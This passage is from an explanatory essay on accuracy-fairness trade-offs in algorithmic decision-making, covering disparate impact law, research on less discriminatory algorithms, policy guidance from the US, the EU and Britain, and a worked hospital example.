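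Fazelpour objects that such figures measure properties of a model, not the social goals they are supposed to represent. In court, this objection is stronger against accuracy than against disparity. Disparate impact law looks at selection rates, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that fairness requires equal rates. But a defendant who cites accuracy assumes that the recorded outcome represents a real business need. If a hospital defended its risk score by showing how well it predicted spending, a plaintiff could reply that the programme was meant for the sickest patients. If managers make the final decisions, the model's figures also may not describe the practice that caused the disparity.

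### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues start from the observation that many different models are often about equally accurate. For example, consider the bank with 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Its model is right about 154 of the 200, but so is this invented alternative:

| Model | Approved in A (would repay / default) | Approved in B (would repay / default) | Correct predictions |
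|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 60 (48 / 12) | 30 (24 / 6) | 154 |
| Alternative | 50 (42 / 8) | 40 (30 / 10) | 154 |

The alternative narrows the gap in approval rates from 30 percentage points to 10, but a bank that compared models only on accuracy would have no reason to choose it.

Black and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms before they deploy a model with disparate effects. Developers already train and compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so they could compare disparities at the same time. Plaintiffs often lack the data, money and expertise to search for alternatives themselves.

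Black and colleagues also find support in the history of the doctrine. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that to prove business necessity, an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would work equally well with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court said that the plaintiff should show the alternative, but only in passing. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 still expected employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test. After a 1989 ruling made these cases harder for plaintiffs, Congress restored the law on alternatives as it had stood the day before that ruling, but did not specify what that law was. Black and colleagues argue that this history allows for their view, and that a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable effort would find an equally accurate one with less disparity.

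Black and colleagues give the practical example of Upstart, which uses machine learning to underwrite loans. An independent monitor found models with less disparity that performed comparably to the original, even though it did not explore every stage of development. This is only one company, and Black and colleagues accept that a search may not reduce disparity by much, since a model with a low error rate makes few mistakes that could be redistributed.

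### Which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible

A defendant might argue that when base rates differ, some disparity is the unavoidable price of accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when this is true. They measure a model's value to the firm as

$$U=\text{TPR}-\lambda\,\text{FPR},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the false positive rate counts against the true positive rate. They measure disparity as the difference between the groups' selection rates.

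Suppose a firm makes perfect decisions, so that $U=1$ and the disparity equals the gap in base rates. To close that gap, it must either reject people who have the good outcome in the group with the higher base rate, or accept people who do not have it in the other group. The cheaper option gives the highest utility possible without any disparity:

$$U^*=1-\min\!\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\,\frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1-BR_2).$$

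Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $BR_1$ and $BR_2$ are their base rates ($BR_1$ is the higher one), and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. If a firm's model has a utility of $U^*$ or less, some other set of decisions gives the firm at least as much utility and has no disparity.

In the bank's case, $n_1$, $n_2$, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are all 100. If $\lambda$ is 1, $U^*$ is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The bank's model is only 77% accurate, so differing base rates do not explain its disparity. Even a model that is 95% accurate could have a gap as small as 10 points, compared with 20 for perfect decisions.

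However, the calculation uses everyone's actual outcome, which the bank does not know when it decides. Laufer and colleagues warn that the alternatives may not be available to a real model. In the other loan example, the bank knew only that each applicant had a 0.8, 0.4 or 0.3 chance of repaying. A single threshold was right 73.75% of the time, and no other rule based on those records was as accurate. Under the formula, the limit for those base rates is about 93%, but the bank had no equally accurate alternative without better data.

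The theorem therefore refutes the general defence that unequal base rates make disparity unavoidable. A firm could still argue that its model is close to the best its data allow, but it would normally need to have searched for alternatives to show that.

### Why better scores do not prove that an alternative exists

A plaintiff might produce a model that beats the firm's on both accuracy and disparity, but Laufer and colleagues show that this is not enough, because the model may be unusable. For example, a rule could approve everyone in a bank's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no disparity among the new applicants, but no bank could approve every new applicant.

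A court could easily reject that rule, but a flexible model that has memorised its training data has a milder form of the same fault. Testing the model on held-back records would normally reveal this, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data, and new repayment records arrive slowly.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is *reasonably projected* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have significantly less disparity. If both models are of the same type, such as decision trees of the same depth, a court can usually base the projection on their measured scores. If a bank with few records uses logistic regression and the plaintiff proposes a large neural network instead, the court also has to consider whether the network has overfitted.

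The court must also decide which data to use. Suppose the bank chose arbitrarily between two models that looked identical before deployment, and later applications show that the other model would have produced less disparity. Laufer and colleagues think a court deciding whether the bank did wrong should use only the data available before deployment, because the bank could not have known about the difference. But if the court is deciding which model the bank should use from now on, it has good reason to consider the later data too. They leave open how a court should reconcile judging the bank's past choice with reducing future disparity.

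### How hard it is to find one

A firm might also say that finding the least discriminatory model is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof relates it to the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. Each kind of applicant the bank approves changes the gap by a different amount, and finding the best combination can require an enormous search.

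Laufer and colleagues prove that getting close to the best combination is much easier, because an efficient method can do it to any desired precision. If the law requires an alternative to be better by a meaningful margin, a firm within that margin of the minimum is safe. Both proofs assume that the firm knows the true probability for every kind of applicant, so they don't show how well a firm can search with limited data.

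To test a realistic search, they used two of the standard benchmarks, Adult and German Credit. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training records or, for random forests only, by changing the random seed. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and measured it on another. The table compares the chosen version with the average of the 100 on Adult:

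| Model | What they varied | Change in the gap (percentage points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training records | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training records | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training records | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 |

Both measures improved for the random forest. The logistic regression lost utility, so it would not count as an alternative under a strict test. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, no change was significant.

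These gains are modest, and a firm that had already picked its most accurate version might gain less than one with an average version. But the search was crude. It selected models without regard to utility and did not try new features or data, the changes that produced the joint improvements in property tax assessments.

The chosen random forest was often not the fairest of the 100 on new records. When the researchers varied the training records on Adult, it was the fairest only 37% of the time. On German Credit, the success rate for every model was between 0.4% and 1.8%, compared with 1% for a random guess. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for this, because a duty to search could otherwise create evidence against the firms that comply with it.

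### Whether a firm may use a different threshold for each group

The models in that experiment do not need an applicant's group as an input. But the most accurate way to meet a parity constraint usually involves a separate threshold for each group, and Rodolfa and colleagues found very small losses in accuracy when they ranked people within groups. A lower threshold for one race could count as disparate treatment. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

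Forbidding lenders to treat applicants differently by group can greatly increase the accuracy lost to parity. In the loan example with three levels of risk, the bank can approve 60 people in each group with 69.25% accuracy, but only by accepting some group B applicants with a 0.3 chance of repaying while rejecting all group A applicants with the same chance. If the law forbids this and the bank cannot otherwise tell the groups apart, the most accurate rule with equal approval rates approves everyone with a 0.4 chance but only a random half of those with a 0.8 chance. That rule is 58.75% accurate, and no sensible bank would adopt it.

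The bank can still halve the gap by lowering the threshold to 0.4 for everybody. This loses only 1.5 points of accuracy, the same as before, because only group B has applicants with a 0.4 chance.

It is less clear whether a firm may use race to compare models and then deploy one that ignores it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, choosing a model because it has the smallest racial gap could be illegal.

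But the Court also said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. A search before deployment resembles designing a test more than discarding its results. This gives firms an argument for searching early, though a court might not accept it.

### American law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, dropped its pending disparate impact cases within about a month, according to Workforce Bulletin's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination"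 Enforcement* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up such claims in August 2026.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued, arguing that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rules apply while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027.

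In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts. In August it proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding (HUD, 2026), as the Justice Department had done in December 2025. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and an agency cannot overturn that decision by repealing a regulation.

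Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, also still provides for disparate impact claims. The Workforce Bulletin notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC and that employees can still bring their own cases. But the EEOC may soon rescind the 1978 guidelines that Black and colleagues cite in favour of a search. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

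Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 covering employment, housing and lending, among other areas, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, come close to the duty that Black and colleagues want. Employers must show that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same objective, and can cite their own bias testing in their defence, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. A similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) of AFSA, a lenders' trade association.

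States are also defending their power to enforce these laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (NFHA, 2026). The National Law Review describes a lawsuit, co-led by California and Illinois, over federal housing guidance that allegedly stops state agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law allows them. A company that uses one hiring model nationwide may therefore have to justify it in California while the EEOC ignores its effects.

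### Proportionality in Britain and the European Union

The closest British and EU concept is *indirect discrimination*. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if the defendant shows that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives similarly require the means to be appropriate and necessary. Defendants therefore have to address alternatives as part of their justification, as Black and colleagues think American defendants should.

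British courts also weigh the organisation's needs against the discriminatory effect, so an accurate model could be unlawful even if no alternative is as accurate. In the loan example, lowering the threshold to 0.4 for everyone would add 15 loans. The bank should expect 6 of them to be repaid and 9 to default. Under the strict American test, the lower threshold is not equally effective, so the plaintiff would lose. A British court could ask whether avoiding 9 defaults justifies refusing 6 people who would have repaid and leaving the gap in approval rates at 30 points instead of 15.

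## What policy guidance asks of those who weigh the trade-offs

Courts usually examine a trade-off after someone complains about a disparity. Regulators and standards bodies also write for an earlier stage, when an organisation is still designing or buying a model. Most of their texts mention trade-offs between accuracy and other goals. Some take these trade-offs as given, while others tell the organisation to look for ways to avoid them.

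### Guidance in the United States, the EU and Britain

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as validity, interpretability and fairness, and warns that an organisation may have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability. It says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake, and that the organisation should decide openly and give its reasons.

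A hospital could follow this advice and still repeat the central mistake of the health programme that predicted spending. It could measure how much accuracy it would lose by requiring parity, consult patients and publish its reasons without noticing that it was predicting the wrong thing. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST does ask for accuracy measures that consider how people and AI work together and that hold up outside the training conditions. It also warns that a system with balanced predictions is still unfair if, for example, disabled people cannot use it. But it makes these points separately from its advice on trade-offs. NIST is now revising the framework.

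In 2019 an expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. A passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* says that tensions between the group's requirements may lead to "inevitable trade-offs". Developers should acknowledge these and assess the risk to fundamental rights. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. According to the summary *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group considers some rights, such as human dignity, too important to balance against anything else. A rule on the Pareto frontier could therefore still be unacceptable. But the group, like NIST, mostly advises on what to do once a trade-off arises.

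Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), puts more emphasis on avoiding trade-offs. Inside Privacy's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* reports that the ICO considered the choice between explainability and accuracy "often a false dichotomy". The ICO's later guidance, *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, tells organisations to look for technical ways to minimise the need for a trade-off. It also tells them to decide who is accountable for the final choice, get independent approval, review the choice as techniques improve, and be ready to halt the system. An organisation that buys a model should evaluate the model's trade-offs independently.

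A search for technical remedies might not uncover a bad label, since a hospital could work hard on predicting spending more fairly without questioning whether spending is the right thing to predict. The ICO's advice on impact assessments is more helpful. The ICO asks organisations to show that they considered less risky ways to achieve the same purpose, and to document how human and algorithmic accuracy might compare. Its guidance interprets data protection law, which binds those organisations, but is not itself a statutory code.

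### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, essential services and justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and how it was measured. Other articles require providers to look for harmful biases in their data and correct them, make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and design it so that people can oversee and override it.

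The Act does not specify how to trade these duties off against each other. A provider must not use its model's accuracy as a reason to ignore bias, but the word "appropriate" leaves room for a somewhat less accurate model that people understand better. The Act also does not clearly require a readable model, since good instructions and confidence scores might be enough for users to interpret an output.

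Under two less prominent provisions, providers must record any trade-offs they made to meet the requirements and must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. The second provision comes close to requiring providers to check whether the recorded outcome matches the intended one, but it appears among the rules on data and isn't presented as a test of whether a trade-off is real.

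None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets more organisations, including users of high-risk systems, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a hospital cannot check whether its decisions are less accurate for one ethnic group.

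### Fazelpour's proposals

Fazelpour wants ethical review to cover a system's whole life, from the choice of what to predict to the way staff use the model and developers update it. An ethics committee that sees only finished models can choose a point on the frontier, but developers have already made the choices that determined where the frontier lies. Kleinberg and colleagues had proposed that investigators examine the predicted outcome, the features and the training objective, and Fazelpour would add what happens after training.

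This would require new records. Developers already write data sheets and model cards, which describe datasets and models, but an auditor can learn little from these about the people who use the models. A fuller record might show which cases staff handle badly, whether their mistakes overlap with the model's, and how they combine its predictions with their own judgement. For the loan officer in the earlier example, it would show that the bank's model performs poorly on self-employed applicants and that she is supposed to take over those applications. Fazelpour suggests learning from medical device regulators, who already have methods for assessing how people use a device.

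Organisations should also document and defend how they manage updates. A bank may be able to justify a model when it first deploys it, but that justification may no longer hold if the model or the applicants change. The record could include the compatibility score described earlier, which measures how many of the old model's correct predictions an update has kept.

Fazelpour also wants ethicists and engineers to work in mixed teams rather than separately. As an example of this separation, he cites a US government recruitment drive that defined "AI talent" as skill in data science and technology. A data scientist may not know that less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, and a health researcher who does know may never see the label the model is trained to predict. Mixed teams could catch such errors, but they often have trouble communicating, and they seem to need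 sustained support from leaders and fairly equal power between disciplines. Fazelpour leaves open whether to hire people trained in several fields or to connect groups of specialists.

More precise records could also cause conflict. The admissions committee in the earlier example could agree to look for "good applicants" because the phrase was vague. Fazelpour calls this constructive ambiguity and argues that it can support fair procedures and trust. He criticises Kleinberg and colleagues for treating precision as wholly good, but they have a point, since vagueness can also hide discrimination. A college might get some of the benefits of both vagueness and precision by giving the committee separate scores for, say, grades and likelihood of graduating. Members could weigh these case by case while the college tracked whom they admitted from each group.

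### Starting from tensions or from the wider system

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone and colleagues (2019) argue that principles such as fairness are too general to settle hard cases, and that AI ethics should focus on the tensions between them. One example is the tension between making decisions more accurate and treating people fairly and equally. This approach makes it harder for an organisation to endorse both principles and leave its staff to deal with the conflict. It could also lead people to assume that two values conflict because they appear on a list of tensions. That risk is smaller if they treat a tension as a reason to investigate, and Whittlestone and colleagues accept that some tensions may be only apparent.

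Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, assume that goals conflict and want organisations to map the trade-offs case by case. They quote Kearns and Roth's argument that every model is either off the Pareto frontier, and therefore bad, or on it, in which case choosing it implies a numerical weighting of error against unfairness. The argument is persuasive when a model decides alone and everyone accepts the measures of error and unfairness, but it is weaker when the model advises people. The loan officer made better decisions with the less accurate of two models, yet Kearns and Roth's argument would rule that model out if it was also no fairer than the other.

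Watson and colleagues also point out that the alternative to an algorithm is often a bureaucracy that sorts people into broad categories and has its own flaws. Reviewing only the new model can therefore make the existing arrangement look better than it is. When Amsterdam rejected the model, it went back to caseworkers whose biases it had already measured.

Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), ask policymakers to examine the organisation around a technology, whether the technology can solve the problem, and who has power over whom. They describe a system at Duke University Hospital that helps staff identify sepsis. Its designers had planned around doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of interpreting the output and fitting it into patients' care. An experiment that tested the system only with doctors would have missed the nurses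 and technicians it depended on.

The question of whether technology can solve the problem matters when even a perfect model would not help. In 2016, to reduce fraud and waste, American lawmakers required home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to log their visits in an app that tracks their location. But much of care work does not divide into separate tasks, and workers found the app burdensome and felt spied on. A better balance between the app's accuracy and its fairness would not have solved these problems.

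### Objections to broader review

Reviews like these are slow and expensive. Fazelpour concedes that involving more people can cause delays. The EU postponed its own rules partly because late technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Caution also has risks. Watson and colleagues warn that red tape could hold back life-saving medical tools.

The ICO says the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Some of the most useful checks take few resources compared with building a model. For example, a hospital can ask what its label measures before it trains anything. Testing a model with staff takes far more resources. Proportionality eases this burden, but a small clinic may still have to rely on trials at other hospitals, even though its own staff and patients differ.

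Another objection is that organisations can use "context" as an excuse. They can always say that their circumstances are special, and an auditor may be unable to prove otherwise. Chen and Metcalf acknowledge that some technologists have arguably used the word "sociotechnical" to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's responsibility. They reply that the term describes a method of observation, not everything that is too hard to do.

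Specific questions are harder to evade. An auditor can check whether a hospital compared its label with a better measure of illness, or whether it recorded how often staff overruled the model. The ICO's *Data protection by design*, an audit toolkit, turns some trade-offs into such checks. One is whether an organisation has documented its assessment of the balance between human work and automation. Such documents show that somebody made an assessment, but an auditor also needs the underlying data to judge its quality.

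Regulators also need tests that they can apply consistently, and firms need to know in advance whether they will pass. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that fairness and transparency remain difficult to measure and that turning regulation into technical requirements risks ambiguity. Accuracy on a fixed dataset is much easier to standardise. According to Chen and Metcalf, negotiators of the EU's AI Act rejected a parliamentary proposal that would have required standards to consider "sociotechnical aspects".

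But regulators can measure decisions as well as models. They can require a hospital to report how many sick patients its staff found with the model's help, and how this differed between groups. These tests take longer and their results depend on the staff, so they are poorly suited to approving a product that thousands of hospitals will use. A regulator could set minimum standards for the model and require each large user to test its own decisions. Testing the model alone is not enough, because a model can do well in internal tests but not in live use, as Amsterdam's did.

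### A hospital chooses between two models

Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who are developing kidney damage, so that specialists can treat them early. It can use an opaque model or a readable points score. The specialists can see 2,000 of every 10,000 patients, so each model flags that many. The invented figures in the table show the share of cases found at each stage of the hospital's deliberation.

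| Stage | Opaque model | Readable model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on existing records | 85% | 72% | 13 |
| After checking the outcome | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| After trying alternatives | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| When staff use the models | 82% | 78% | 4 |

The recorded outcome is incomplete because the records show kidney damage only in patients whose doctors ordered a blood test. For a trial period, the hospital tests all 10,000 patients and finds 1,200 cases, of which ordinary testing would have found 1,000. The opaque model flagged 850 of those 1,000 but only 50 of the other 200, because it had partly learned which patients doctors test. The readable score flagged 720 of the 1,000 and 96 of the 200. When all 1,200 cases are counted, the opaque model's lead in the share of cases flagged falls from 13 percentage points to 7, so almost half of the original gap came from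 the incomplete records.

**The alternatives.** The hospital retrains the opaque model on the complete test results and replaces the points score with an explainable boosting machine, which doctors can read as a set of graphs. Both changes help. The hospital also checks its current practice, in which ward staff call a specialist when they are worried, and finds that it catches 60% of cases. Either model would improve on that, so a long deliberation also harms patients. For every 1,200 cases that occur while the hospital decides, the readable model alone would have found 180 more than current practice.

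The hospital then tries each model with staff on similar wards. It includes nurses, because the experience at Duke suggests that they may do most of the work of using the model. Staff catch some of the cases that each model misses, and they catch more of those missed by the readable model, but the opaque model still leads by 4 points. If there were 1,200 cases in each half of the trial, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points. The hospital also compares the results across ethnic groups, since a good average could hide worse care for one of them. If staff had found more cases with the readable model, the hospital could have chosen it without sacrificing accuracy.

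If early treatment works, many flagged patients will never develop kidney damage. A model retrained on their records could then predict low risk for similar patients, much as the pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors might notice this in the readable model's graphs. With the opaque model, the hospital would have to record who received early treatment and test for the error after every update. The hospital should also require the vendor to report which cases a new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

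If the hospital can manage those risks, it still has to choose between finding about 48 more patients in every 1,200 cases and having a model that staff and patients can inspect. The argument for the opaque model is strong for early warnings, because a needless flag usually leads to little more than an extra consultation. Jurors in Manchester and Coventry also preferred accuracy in medicine. But if the hospital used the same predictions to ration dialysis machines, patients would have a much stronger claim to know the rule. It could use the opaque model for warnings and a published rule for rationing. It would then keep the early diagnoses while making rationing open to challenge, and would face the conflict only in rationing.

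The data scientists can estimate the gap and the doctors can estimate what early treatment achieves, but neither estimate determines what the hospital owes its patients. The ICO holds senior managers accountable for such choices and says they cannot delegate this responsibility to engineers. The hospital's board should therefore decide about the warning system after hearing from nurses, doctors and patients. It should also publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider. A rule for rationing dialysis should come from a public body responsible for the whole health system, because otherwise a patient's chance of getting a machine could depend on which hospital's board set the rule.
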